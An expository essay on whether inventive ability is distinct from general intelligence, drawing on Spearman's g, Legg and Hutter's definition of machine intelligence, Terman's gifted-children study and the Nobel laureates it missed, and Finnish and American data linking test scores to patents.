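# Inventive Ability and General Intelligence

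## What the question asks, and what "intelligence" means in it

Inventive ability is the capacity to produce new designs or discoveries that work. People vary widely in it, a few animals make simple tools, and computer programs have begun to produce designs that no engineer had drawn. Researchers disagree about what it consists of, and especially about whether it is the same as general intelligence or a separate ability that a very clever person or a very capable machine might lack.

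The statistician I. J. Good made the question important for artificial intelligence with a short argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed every human at all intellectual activities would design better machines than people can.

Good treats inventive ability as part of general intelligence, which he can do because he defined his machine as better than people at all intellectual activities, including design. His definition does not cover a machine that beats people at most such activities, or only at the ones that tests measure. Whether such a machine would design well depends on what "intelligence" means and on how closely inventive ability is related to it.

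### The general factor and IQ

In psychology, "intelligence" usually refers to a pattern in test scores. In *General Intelligence*, the English psychologist Charles Spearman (1904) compared 33 preparatory school pupils in four school subjects, in music, and in how small a difference in pitch they could hear. The pitch figures come from the 22 pupils who took music lessons. A correlation of 1 means that two measures put the pupils in exactly the same order, and a correlation of 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

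| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen numbers are positive. Pupils who did well in classics tended to do well in French, which is no surprise, but they also tended to have a better ear. Spearman's explanation was that every performance depends partly on one factor common to all of them and partly on something peculiar to itself. In modern notation, a pupil's score on test i is

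xᵢ = λᵢg + sᵢ

where g is the pupil's standing on the common factor, λᵢ (the test's "loading") is how strongly the test depends on it, and sᵢ is a remainder unrelated to g and to the other remainders. With all scores on a common scale, the correlation between any two tests is then simply the product of their loadings, λᵢλⱼ. For Spearman's table the loadings come out at about 0.96 for classics, 0.88 for French, 0.80 for English, 0.75 for mathematics, 0.67 for pitch and 0.65 for music. Multiply classics by music and the result is 0.62, against an observed 0.63. The worst fit is French with pitch, 0.59 against 0.65. Six numbers thus reproduce fifteen correlations to within 0.06, and this is the sense in which one factor, the general factor or g, summarises the table.

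An IQ score is an estimate of g from a battery of tests. It was originally a quotient, so a ten-year-old who performed like an average twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Modern tests place results on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and, in the United States, a standard deviation of 15, so a score of 115 is higher than those of about 84 per cent of the comparison group. An IQ therefore always describes how someone compares with other people, as the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence*.

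g also describes differences between people, so it can't be calculated from a single pupil's scores. If all 33 children had scored the same on every measure, the table would have shown no g, though each child could still have translated Latin. Every one of Spearman's pupils could speak, and speech presumably helped them in every lesson, but because they all shared this ability, it explains none of the differences between them. Whatever lets human beings invent so much more than other animals may also be common to nearly all people, in which case an IQ test would not detect it.

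A good fit to one factor also doesn't prove that a single ability produces it. Spearman believed in a "common fundamental Function", but Godfrey Thomson, another psychologist, soon showed that positive correlations can arise without any general ability. If the mind had 100 small independent abilities and each test drew on a random 50 of them, any two tests would share about 25, and their scores would correlate at about 0.5. Spearman's own school records also contained more than one common factor. What two Latin exercises shared overlapped only 74 per cent with what two French exercises shared, so part of what each pair shared was specific to its language. In modern batteries, g typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between people on a given test. The rest has other sources, including measurement error, so an ability such as inventing can vary considerably independently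 of g.

### Intelligence as the ability to reach goals

IQ scores are a poor measure of intelligence in anything that is not human. Tests for people include repeating digits and doing sums, which Legg and Hutter observe are trivial for a machine. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) note that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but they infer very little from this. Such puzzles may correlate with a wider set of abilities within one species, but the correlation is not guaranteed to hold in a different kind of system.

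AI researchers therefore tend to define intelligence by what an agent can bring about. Legg and Hutter drew on existing definitions, many of them by psychologists, and condensed them into one sentence: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In a shorter paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, they stress that the range must include possibilities which the agent could not wholly foresee, so that it has to learn. The mathematical version is a weighted sum:

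Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, the sum runs over environments μ, V is the reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count the most.

The weighting has critics. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the measurement of decisions across many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, to justify the halving. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to any single scale. They argue that goals and environments are too numerous and varied to sort and weight non-arbitrarily. Someone who gives much weight to seeing and grasping will rank the same systems differently from someone who emphasizes verbal puzzles, and neither ranking is correct. They keep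 the definition but reject the idea that it yields one number.

Other writers include efficiency in the definition. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI, calls Legg and Hutter's idea the "optimization power" concept in *What is Intelligence?* (2013). The institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had argued in *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008) that measuring intelligence requires dividing this power by the resources the system used, or by the amount of earlier optimisation that went into building it. The term "cross-domain" excludes a program that can only play chess. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet similarly defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what its makers built into it and how much practice it has had. By this standard, a program that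 plays one game superbly after millions of practice games is very skilled but perhaps not very intelligent.

These definitions differ on how intelligent a search is if it finds a working design by trying millions of candidates. Legg and Hutter's measure depends only on the result, whereas Yudkowsky's and Chollet's rate the search lower the more resources it uses.

All of them, though, make inventing part of general intelligence. Some goals, such as spanning a river too wide for any known bridge or curing an infection for which there is no drug, can't be reached with existing means. An agent that reaches many kinds of goals in many settings will therefore sometimes have to invent the missing means. This follows from the wording alone, but how inventing relates to g is an empirical question. In IQ tests, people define words, continue patterns of shapes and repeat digits backwards. They don't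 invent anything, so only a comparison of test scores with what people go on to invent can show whether the two are related.

The broad definition counts inventing as part of intelligence, but it doesn't settle how closely inventive ability improves along with other abilities. An exploratory forum essay, *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, describes two ways a general mind might work. It might use one method that suits nearly every problem, so that any improvement to the method would also improve inventing. Or it might use a collection of narrow methods, with some procedure for choosing and combining them, and then it could get better at most things and remain a poor inventor. As evidence for a collection, the essay cites people who can't recognise faces after damage to one region of the brain but can still tell other objects apart. As evidence for a single method, it notes that the visual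 cortex of people born blind takes on other work, such as reading Braille. Both findings concern perception, so they are weak evidence about invention.

### Invention, insight and causal understanding

Invention is the making of a new design that works. Innovation is its adoption, when somebody manufactures the design, other people buy it, and habits change. Douglas Engelbart's laboratory in California had a working computer mouse in the 1960s, but most computer users first held one in the 1980s or later. Inventive ability concerns the work in the laboratory. The spread of the mouse also depended on capital, prices and the arrival of cheap computers, so sales figures are poor evidence of how inventive anyone was. Someone who works out the design of a familiar tool without ever having seen one has also done what an inventor does, even though the design is not new to the world.

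Two further terms describe how a person might arrive at a design. *Insight* is solving a problem by seeing it in a new way, often suddenly, rather than by step-by-step trial. In a classic task by the psychologist Karl Duncker, people receive a candle, some matches and a box of tacks, and must attach the candle to a wall. Those who solve it stop seeing the box as a container. They empty it, tack it to the wall and stand the candle on it.

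*Causal understanding* is knowing which features of a thing make it work, well enough to predict what a change will do. A baker can make a loaf by following a recipe, but one who understands yeast can also predict that scalding water will leave the dough flat. Some psychologists attribute causal understanding of tools and objects to a separate ability that they call technical reasoning.

Insight and causal understanding often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A sudden idea may rest on a mistake about how the thing works, and a thorough understanding of a mechanism may come from years of measurement without any sudden insight. At least in principle, a person could also reach a good design with neither, by varying an existing design and keeping whatever works better.

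### What "the same as" can mean

Explanations that appeal to intelligence can be circular. *The Futility of Intelligence*, another forum post, complains that people use "intelligence" much as they once used "magic". The claim that an AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology, for example, predicts the same thing with the words about intelligence removed. One reader replied that the word does add information, because saying that a general won because he was intelligent rules out that he won through luck or larger numbers. That reply holds if somebody can assess the general's intelligence apart from his victories. Likewise, "she invented it because she is inventive" explains something only if her inventiveness shows elsewhere, in other problems or in a test. So anyone who claims that inventive ability and general intelligence are the same needs to specify what observation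 would count against the claim, and that depends on which of five relations the claim asserts.

| Relation of inventive ability to general intelligence | What it claims | What would tell against it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | There is one capacity with two names | A person, animal or machine with much of one and little of the other |
| A part of it | Inventing runs on the same processes as other intelligent work | Training or injury that changes general performance and leaves inventing as it was |
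| Correlated with it | Those who have more of one tend to have more of the other | No relation in a large sample that covers the full range of both |
| General intelligence is necessary | Nobody invents below a certain level of it | A genuine inventor below that level |
| General intelligence is sufficient | Enough of it brings invention, given knowledge, materials, time and the wish to invent | Highly intelligent people who have all of these, try for years and produce nothing new |

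Identity is the strongest of these claims, and if it is true, so are the other four. Correlation is the weakest, and a few exceptions cannot refute it. Spearman remarked that the best musician in his school ranked far from the top intellectually, although music correlated with every subject in the table. He explained that a correlation describes a tendency, and that one can even calculate from it how many exceptions to expect. A dull inventor or a brilliant person who never invents anything is therefore not evidence against a correlation between g and inventing, though the dull inventor would refute the claim that high intelligence is necessary.

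The size of a correlation also depends on the group measured. Among village children, Spearman found an average correlation of 0.38 between the sharpness of their senses and their intelligence as judged by three people. Among students at Columbia University, laboratory tests correlated with course marks at an average of only 0.06. If inventing required a fair amount of g but more g didn't help, the two would correlate in the general population but hardly at all among the very clever, so two accurate studies could report opposite results.

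The claim that general intelligence is sufficient for inventive ability needs a list of conditions, or it is false for uninteresting reasons. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a server that holds a language model, standing in a desert without power. Its failure there is not evidence about its intelligence, and neither is the failure of a gifted engineer who has no workshop. The list must stay short, because adding "and whatever else inventors have" would make the claim trivially true.

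The claim that inventing is part of general intelligence has two readings. In the broad sense of "general intelligence", the claim is true by definition, and a mind that cannot invent has less general intelligence than it would if it could. The second reading, given in the table, is a hypothesis about processes and could be false.

Even a perfect correlation between inventive ability and general intelligence in people would not prove that they are the same ability. Nearly every animal with a heart also has kidneys, but they are different organs. In people, both abilities depend on the same brain, childhood and education, any of which might make them occur together even if they are separable in principle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to have "strange intelligence", a mixture of superhuman and subhuman abilities not found in any human. If they are right, patterns found in people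 are weak grounds for predictions about machines, and we need evidence from the machines themselves.

### Three positions

One position is that inventing means applying general intelligence to a goal that there is not yet any way to reach, so more intelligence brings more invention. People who already think this will find Good's argument easiest to accept.

A rival position holds that inventive ability belongs to individuals but is distinct from general intelligence, so a person can have a great deal of one and little of the other. In *Beyond Smart*, the programmer and investor Paul Graham (2021) argues that Einstein stood out because he had important new ideas; being very smart was a precondition for having them, "but the two are not identical". In the table's terms, Graham holds that high intelligence is necessary but not sufficient. He lists several other ingredients rather than a single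 inventive faculty: an obsessive interest in some topic, independence of mind (which he hesitates to separate from intelligence), techniques that people can learn, skill at writing, the right colleagues and enough sleep. He rejects "creativity" as a name for the missing part because it is vague, is not separable from intelligence and would not account for the whole gap.

Graham's evidence is the common observation that universities and research laboratories contain many very clever people who achieve little. This suggests that intelligence isn't enough for invention only if those people were trying to find something new and had the means to do it, and he gives no figures on either point. Achievement is also not quite the same as ability, since a clever person who never cared enough about any problem to spend ten years on it may have had the ability to discover something but never used it.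 Several of Graham's ingredients, including interest and colleagues, look more like conditions for using an ability than parts of one. The case for a distinct inventive ability would be stronger if people with equal intelligence, interest and opportunity still differed widely in what they invented.

The remaining position is that invention comes mainly from groups and their accumulated knowledge, which anthropologists call cumulative culture, and that the individual inventor usually adds a small step to what many others have worked out. On this view, a person of ordinary intelligence in a large, well-connected society may well invent more than a genius in a small, isolated one.

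## Terman's gifted children and the two Nobel laureates he turned away

If inventing is general intelligence applied to a new kind of goal, children with very high IQs should grow up to invent more than other people. Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, produced the best-known evidence on this. In 1916 he published the Stanford-Binet, his adaptation of a French intelligence test for American schools. From 1921 he gathered children who scored near the top of its scale, and he and his successors followed them for the rest of their lives. Writers who think that inventive ability is separate from intelligence often cite the study, mainly because two boys who failed to get into it later won Nobel Prizes.

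### The children and the two boys

Terman's assistants searched elementary schools in Los Angeles, San Francisco and the East Bay and found a core group of 643 children with IQs of 135 or higher. According to Stanford Magazine's *The Vexing Legacy of Lewis Terman* (2000), he also enrolled children from his earlier studies, hundreds more recommended by volunteer testers or school principals, many siblings, and his own son and daughter. By 1928 he had 1,528 subjects aged 3 to 28, with an average IQ of 151. Most were white, urban and middle class.

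The children Terman studied did very well by ordinary standards. Two-thirds earned bachelor's degrees, about ten times the national rate, and the group came to include 97 PhDs, 57 medical doctors and 92 lawyers. In 1954 the men in white-collar jobs had a median salary of $10,556, compared with about $5,800 for such men nationally. The group also included Ancel Keys, the physiologist who linked cholesterol to heart disease, and Norris Bradbury, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory. But none of them won a Nobel Prize, according to Albert Hastorf, the psychologist who later ran the study.

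Two of the children whom Terman's team tested and rejected later won Nobel Prizes. William Shockley shared the 1956 physics prize for work at Bell Labs that produced the transistor, a replacement for the vacuum tube. Luis Alvarez, who won in 1968, developed hydrogen bubble chambers for studying elementary particles. Both men made new devices that worked, so they had inventive ability.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, in a Nautilus excerpt from his book *The Genius Checklist* (2018), remarks that the two laureates could have skipped the test and still outdone every child who passed it. *A Journey into Chaos*, an article on creativity and the brain, calls Terman's work perhaps the strongest demonstration that creativity and high intelligence are different capacities. The usual conclusion is that IQ does not identify inventors.

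### How many laureates to expect

Nobel Prizes are so rare that even a very good method of selection could easily miss the few future winners in a state's schools. Some invented round numbers make this clear. Suppose that 2 of 168,000 candidates will become laureates, that Terman admits 1 per cent of the candidates (1,680 children), and that a child he admits is k times as likely to win as a child he rejects. The probability that a given laureate is in his sample is then

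1,680k / (1,680k + 166,320) = k / (k + 99)

and, if the two cases are independent, the probability that he misses both is (99 / (k + 99))².

| How many times as likely an admitted child is to win (k) | Laureates expected in the sample | Chance of missing both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (IQ makes no difference) | 0.02 | 98% |
| 10 | 0.18 | 82% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | under 1% |

If a high IQ multiplied a child's chances of winning a Nobel by 100, Terman could expect to admit about one laureate, and he would still miss both about one time in four. Each admitted child would have only about a 1 in 1,700 chance of winning. Missing both is nearly as likely if a high IQ multiplies the chances by 10 as if it makes no difference, so the story of the two boys is little help in deciding between those possibilities. It is some evidence against a factor of 100 and strong evidence against a factor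 of 1,000.

Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020), in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold prevented Terman from identifying future Nobelists*, simulated Terman's procedure on 168,000 candidates. Their model was more realistic because it accounted for the reliability of IQ scores and the relationship between IQ and becoming a laureate. They found that Terman was unlikely to select future laureates, mostly because so few people win the prize and because he set the minimum IQ so high. They also concluded that no practical change to his methods would have led him to select either man. *Genius Revisited Revisited*, an essay about a similar study of gifted pupils in New York, cites the simulation for the estimate that Terman would miss at least one future laureate more than half the time.

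The simulation shows that Terman's failure is unsurprising even if IQ matters. We can't use it to estimate how strongly IQ affects a person's chances of a prize, because that relationship is one of its inputs.

A child's IQ score is only a rough guide to the adult's. *Genius Revisited Revisited* estimates the effect for Hunter College Elementary School in New York, which admitted pupils at about age five and whose pupils had a mean IQ of 157. Scores at that age correlate with adult IQ at perhaps 0.5, so the pupils' expected average as adults is only about 100 + 0.5 × 57, or roughly 128. Terman's children were about 11 on average, and scores at that age are much more stable (the essay quotes a correlation of 0.95 with adult scores). Unstable scores therefore explain less of Terman's result than of Hunter's, and the rarity of the Nobel Prize explains more.

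Shockley was only eight or nine when he took the test. He fell about 11 points short of Terman's nominal minimum of 140, a cutoff that Simonton (2016) calls arbitrary in *Reverse engineering genius*. That puts his score at about 129, still higher than roughly 97 per cent of children, so his career is not evidence that people of ordinary intelligence produce inventions like the transistor. The test also relied heavily on verbal questions and may have underrated a boy whose strength was spatial ability.

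### Terman's most and least successful men

In 1968 Terman's associate Melita Oden compared the 100 most successful men in his high-IQ group with the 100 least successful. She counted a man as successful if his job required his intellectual gifts. The successful men included professors, scientists, doctors and lawyers, and the unsuccessful ones included electronics technicians, policemen, carpenters and pool cleaners. Stanford Magazine reports that the two sets barely differed in average IQ but differed greatly in confidence, persistence and early encouragement from parents.

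Oden's comparison is the main evidence in Terman's study for the view that motivation and character separate inventors from other clever people, but it has several weaknesses. The men had all scored above 135, so their IQs varied much less than the general public's and could not have explained much of the difference in their success. Confidence may be a result of success as well as a cause. Terman also wrote letters of recommendation for his subjects and helped several of them get into Stanford and other universities, so some of their success was partly his doing. Finally, Oden found out who used their intelligence at work, which a successful lawyer could do without ever inventing or discovering anything.

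### Cox's 301 eminent people

Terman chose children with high IQs and waited to see what they achieved. In the second volume of his *Genetic Studies of Genius*, his graduate student Catharine Cox (1926) instead started with eminent people and worked back to their IQs. She took the most famous names from a published list, 192 creators and 109 leaders, among them Newton, Beethoven and Napoleon. Their eminence ranks were based on how much space reference works gave them.

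None of these people had taken an IQ test, so Cox estimated their scores from biographies, as Terman had already done for the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. At four, Galton wrote to his sister that he could read any English book, recite 52 lines of Latin poetry and add up any sum. The test's items for four-year-olds included naming a key, a knife and a penny and repeating three numbers. Terman judged that the boy's mental age was almost twice his real age, which gives an IQ of nearly 200 on the old quotient. Cox improved on this method by compiling a chronology of each person's early development from several biographies and having independent raters estimate an IQ from it.

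People with higher estimated IQs tended to be more eminent. The correlation was moderate and remained after Cox corrected for the uneven quality of the biographies. Simonton and Song (2009) again found that eminence rose with IQ in *Eminence, IQ, physical and mental health, and achievement domain*, which reanalysed 282 of her cases with unpublished data from a later study. There were many exceptions. The Venetian historian Paolo Sarpi had an estimated IQ of 195 but ranked 242nd in eminence, and Copernicus had one of the lower estimates despite his eminence.

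Cox also assessed 100 of the 301 on 67 character traits. She concluded that people with high intelligence and the greatest persistence become more eminent than people with the highest intelligence and somewhat less persistence.

Simonton argues in his Nautilus excerpt that Cox's IQs and Terman's measure different things. Terman's Stanford-Binet measured how early a child acquired skills that nearly everyone has by adulthood, such as reading and arithmetic. Cox's raters often relied on specialized skills that few adults ever acquire. If a rater gave a boy a high IQ because he composed good music at eight, that IQ would "predict" his fame as a composer, whatever his general intelligence was. Part of Cox's correlation may therefore reflect early signs of the talent that later made the person famous.

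Simonton (2020) points out in *Galton, Terman, Cox* that one real advantage of Cox's method was that no one could drop out of the study, since her subjects were born in 1705 on average. But her evidence about persistence has a serious gap, because everyone in the sample was eminent, and people who worked doggedly at a bad idea for thirty years rarely have biographers. Biographers also know how the story ended, and may describe a successful person's stubbornness as persistence. Cox's study is good evidence that eminent people are usually persistent, but it doesn't show how much persistence improves anyone's chances of success.

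### Openness, activity and achievement

Studies of living people avoid some of these problems because researchers can measure everyone on the same scales and include people who have achieved little. Jauk, Benedek and Neubauer (2013), in *The Road to Creative Achievement*, tested 297 Austrian adults on reasoning, memory and arithmetic. They also measured openness to experience, a personality trait that combines curiosity with a liking for variety. To measure creative potential, they gave people two minutes at a time to think of unusual uses for objects such as a can or a hairdryer, then scored the number of ideas (fluency) and the quality of the best three (originality).

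The participants then reported what they had done in eight fields, including literature, music, science and engineering. *Creative activities* measured how often in the past ten years they had done things such as write a short story. *Creative achievement* measured how far they had got in a field, from never having engaged in it to having sold work. In the researchers' model, activities lead to achievement, and the other traits can affect either. Each number below is the predicted change, in standard deviations, when a trait is one standard deviation higher and the others stay the same.

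| | Effect on creative activities | Direct effect on creative achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.48 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Fluency | 0.22 | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Originality | 0.25 | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Intelligence | −0.13 (not significant) | 0.32 |
| Creative activities | | 0.67 |

Open people did more creative things, and people who did more creative things achieved more. Openness therefore had an indirect effect on achievement of 0.32 (0.48 × 0.67), the same size as the direct effect of intelligence. Intelligence predicted achievement but not how many creative things people did. Its effect on achievement also seemed stronger among people who did more creative things, with an interaction of 0.28, although one standard measure of fit was better for the model without that interaction.

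These results support the idea that personality and intelligence have different effects, but they are weak evidence about invention. Only one of the eight fields was science and engineering, and the others included cooking and sport. The researchers surveyed everyone once, so they could not check whether activity comes before achievement, and they acknowledge that using one questionnaire to measure both probably exaggerated the link. They also left motivation out of the model, so it provides no evidence for Cox's specific claim about persistence.

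### Whether character explains the gap

Persistence and openness compete with IQ as explanations of who achieves most, but they give much less support to the view that inventive ability is a separate capacity. Someone who works on a problem for ten years may be applying the same general intelligence as someone who gives up after a week. Even if character explained the whole difference between Shockley and a cleverer child who became a lawyer, invention could still be general intelligence plus effort.

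Terman's study refutes the simple claim that a high IQ is sufficient for invention. Hundreds of people with IQs above 135 led comfortable professional lives or did jobs that needed no degree, and made no famous discovery. The policemen and pool cleaners aren't evidence against the more careful claim that a high IQ is sufficient for people who want to invent, because nothing suggests that they were trying to. Other people expected many of the 672 girls to keep house when they grew up, whatever the girls themselves wanted.

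The study also doesn't show that IQ is irrelevant. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, report that combined studies of the general population found an average correlation of 0.16 between cognitive ability and creative achievement, and 0.19 for achievement in science. Even correlations this small can make a large difference at the extremes. If, again for illustration, IQ and scientific achievement both followed bell curves and correlated at 0.19, someone in the top 1 per cent for IQ would be six or seven times as likely as an average candidate to reach an achievement as rare as 2 in 168,000. Terman would still have missed both laureates nearly nine times in ten.

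A better test would follow many more people or count achievements less rare than a Nobel Prize. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) call for comparisons within the top 1 per cent to use large samples, several measures of achievement, a long follow-up, and tests hard enough to separate the very able from the exceptionally able. Terman had the long follow-up, but with 1,528 people he could not have learned much from counting their Nobel Prizes, even if Shockley had been one of them.

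## Who files patents: Finnish conscripts and gifted American children

Nobel Prizes are too rare to study in a sample the size of Terman's, but patents are fairly common. A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to use a new device or process for a limited time, and the application names the people who invented it. Researchers who can match those names to test scores can compare inventors with everyone else.

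In *The Social Origins of Inventors*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2017) linked the military test scores of 352,668 Finnish men born between 1961 and 1984 to census records on their parents and to filings at the European Patent Office. They found 4,754 inventors, or 1.35 per cent of the men. More than three-quarters of Finnish men do military service, usually at about 20, and take a two-hour test soon after they arrive. The test has verbal, arithmetic and visuospatial parts, but "IQ" in the paper means the visuospatial score alone.

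The rates below follow from the paper's counts. The IQ ranges assume that scores follow a bell curve.

| Position on the visuospatial test | Approximate IQ | Became inventors |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | below 81 | 0.2% |
| Second tenth | 81–87 | 0.3% |
| Third tenth | 87–92 | 0.4% |
| Fourth tenth | 92–96 | 0.6% |
| Fifth tenth | 96–100 | 0.8% |
| Sixth tenth | 100–104 | 1.0% |
| Seventh tenth | 104–108 | 1.3% |
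| Eighth tenth | 108–113 | 1.9% |
| Ninth tenth | 113–119 | 2.5% |
| 91st to 95th percentile | 119–125 | 3.6% |
| Top 5 per cent | above 125 | 4.9% |

The share of men who filed a patent rises with each step up in test score. Men in the top 5 per cent were about five times as likely to file one as men in the middle and about 25 times as likely as men in the lowest tenth, but 95 per cent of the top group never did. About one inventor in six, or some 780 men, scored in the lower half, so an above-average score is not necessary for a patent. A bad day or indifference to an army test may explain a few of these low scores, but is unlikely to explain all 780.

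### How much the score explains

Men with high scores tend to have educated and well-paid parents, who might also help them in other ways. Aghion and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of the score while holding constant the parents' income, occupation and education, and the man's age, region and mother tongue. A man in the top 5 per cent of scores was still 3.5 percentage points more likely to invent than a man just below the middle. Having a father in the top 5 per cent of incomes rather than the bottom fifth added only 0.7 points.

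In the paper, IQ accounts for 66 per cent of the explained variation in which men invent, parents' education for 16 per cent and parents' income for under 2 per cent. But all the measured factors together explain only 1.7 per cent of the total variation, and IQ alone explains 0.8 per cent. The other 98 per cent has causes that the economists didn't measure, including luck.

The score can explain only a small share of the variation even though the rates in the table differ greatly. When 1.35 per cent of people invent, the total variation in the outcome is 0.0135 × 0.9865, or about 0.0133. The variation between the rates in the table is about 0.00015, roughly 1 per cent of the total. The share is small because most men in every row, including the top one, have no patent. The score therefore helps predict how many inventors a large group will contain, but it is nearly useless for identifying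 them individually.

The 66 per cent also depends on which factors the economists included. When they added the man's own education, the share of total variation they could explain rose to 7.7 per cent. Education then accounted for 97 per cent of the explained variation and IQ for only 2 per cent. Compared with basic schooling, a master's degree in science or engineering raised the probability of inventing by 10 percentage points and a doctorate by 22. With education included, the effect of a top IQ score fell from 3.5 percentage points to 1.6.

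The 2 per cent figure understates the importance of intelligence. A high score helps a man get into a demanding degree course, so holding his degree constant removes part of the effect of intelligence. The 66 per cent figure overstates it, because leaving education out attributes the effects of what he learned at university to intelligence. The 1.6 points that remain are evidence that the score matters even among men with the same level and type of education.

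### Doctors, lawyers and brothers

A high score might help a man enter any demanding profession and have no special connection with inventing. To check this, Aghion and colleagues repeated the analysis for doctors and lawyers, then calculated how many more of each Finland would have if every man shared a certain advantage.

| If every man had | Inventors | Doctors | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| a score in the top tenth | +183% | +86% | no change |
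| a father with at least a master's degree | +116% | +191% | +188% |
| a father in the top tenth of incomes | +28% | +72% | +81% |

These are illustrations of the size of each effect, not forecasts, since the country's laboratories and law firms could not employ everyone. They suggest that the score matters more for inventing than for medicine or law, and that family background matters less. The comparison with lawyers is a little unfair because lawyers work with words, and a verbal score would probably have predicted who became a lawyer better than a test about shapes.

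The economists also compared brothers, who share parents, a home and many of their genes. Their main sample contained 82,054 men with a brother within three years of their age. Within these families, a brother in the top 5 per cent was 3.2 percentage points more likely to invent than one just below the middle, almost the same as the 3.5 points found in this sample when family ties were ignored. The result also held for brothers at most a year apart. Among brothers born in the same year, the estimate was slightly negative, but that sample had only 4,117 men and a margin of error of nearly 3 points either way.

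The comparison is good evidence that wealth and upbringing don't explain the link between scores and patents, but it can't rule out other differences between brothers that go along with the score. If the higher-scoring brother is also usually the one who likes taking radios apart, some of the effect is due to his interests.

### What parents' education adds

Parents' education also had a considerable effect. Among sons with the same score, having a father with a doctorate rather than basic schooling raised the probability of inventing by 2.8 percentage points. Aghion and colleagues calculate that the son of a father with basic schooling would need to score 50 percentiles higher to make up the difference.

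Educated parents may differ from other parents in many ways, so this does not show that their education was the cause. *Parental Education and Invention* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2023), a revision with data on 1.45 million men and women, used the opening of new Finnish universities to test whether it was. A university near a future parent's birthplace made a degree easier to get, but presumably had little other effect on whether that person's children invented something decades later. By this method, having at least one parent with a master's degree raised a son's probability of inventing by 4.9 percentage points and a daughter's by 1.6.

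For men with test scores, the estimate was 4.6 points, and it fell to 2.9 when the economists held the son's score constant. So most of the effect seems to come from something other than the son's score, although the margin of error is wide. Parents with degrees might pass on knowledge, an interest in science or advice about what to study, but the data can't show which.

The revision confirms that men at the top of the score range are five to six times as likely to invent as men in the middle. Its main text leaves out the 66 per cent figure and the comparisons with doctors, lawyers and brothers, so the source for those results is the 2017 version. The 2017 paper also reported that having a rich father helped high-scoring sons more than other sons. In the revision, Aghion and colleagues found no similar bonus from a parent's master's degree once they used the distance to a university in their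 analysis.

### General intelligence or spatial ability

The visuospatial part of the army test resembles Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people choose the missing piece that completes a pattern. *The social origins and IQ of inventors* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2017) describes this part of the test as the measure that arguably best reflects innate ability. For example, a Finnish school reform raised verbal scores but had no effect on visuospatial ones.

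Using matrix puzzles makes the results harder to interpret. Psychologists often use these puzzles to estimate g, but solving them also takes spatial ability, because people have to picture shapes and compare them. An engineer designing a gearbox might benefit from either, so we can't tell from the score alone which one matters for inventing.

When the economists put all three scores into the same analysis, each contributed separately. The effect of being in the top 5 per cent, compared with being just below the middle, was 2.2 percentage points for the visuospatial score, 1.9 for arithmetic and 1.5 for verbal. If only spatial ability mattered, the verbal score should have added little. In the revision, they also mention that inventing rises even more steeply at the top of a combined score than at the top of the visuospatial score. Both findings suggest that g accounts for a good part of the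 effect.

These results don't show that g accounts for all of the tests' predictive power. Each test measures g imperfectly, so several tests will predict better than one even if only g matters, and the three numbers could look much like this whether or not spatial ability contributes. One result hints that the tests differ. When Aghion and colleagues also held education constant, the verbal score no longer had a detectable effect, while high visuospatial and arithmetic scores still did. Verbal ability may help a future inventor mainly by getting him through school.

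Separating general reasoning from spatial ability requires a test of each, and the reasoning test must contain little spatial content. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has both tests. The psychologist Julian Stanley founded the study at Johns Hopkins University in 1971 to find gifted children by giving the SAT, a university entrance exam for 17-year-olds, to pupils of about 13. The SAT's mathematical and verbal questions are hard enough at that age to show differences even among gifted children.

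*Creativity and Technical Innovation* reports on 563 of these children, all in the top 0.5 per cent of ability, who also took tests of spatial ability in the late 1970s. More than 30 years later, the researchers recorded who had patents and who had published in each of three classes of refereed work. The two SAT scores accounted for 10.8 per cent of the variance among these outcomes. The spatial scores accounted for another 7.6 per cent.

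Psychologists call such a gain *incremental validity*: how much better a prediction becomes when a new test joins those already in use. A new test can predict an outcome well and still have none, if it only repeats what the old tests measure. In the simplest case, with one old test and one new one, the gain in explained variance is

(b − a·r)² / (1 − r²)

where a is the old test's correlation with the outcome, b is the new test's, and r is the correlation between the two tests. Suppose that a is 0.33 and r is 0.4. A new test that predicts the outcome only through what it shares with the old one will have a correlation of 0.33 × 0.4, or about 0.13, and the gain will be zero. If the new test correlates with the outcome at 0.38, the gain is about 7 per cent of the variance. These correlations are invented, and the study used a more complicated method to distinguish several outcomes at once,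 but the reasoning is the same.

The gain of 7.6 per cent is evidence that spatial ability contributes something the SAT does not measure, but it gives no reason to think that spatial ability replaces g. The SAT scores explained more than the spatial scores added, even though the children had all qualified with exceptional SAT results, which left those scores little room to vary. Because of this selection, nobody in the group combined high spatial ability with ordinary general reasoning, so the sample can't show whether such a person would invent much.

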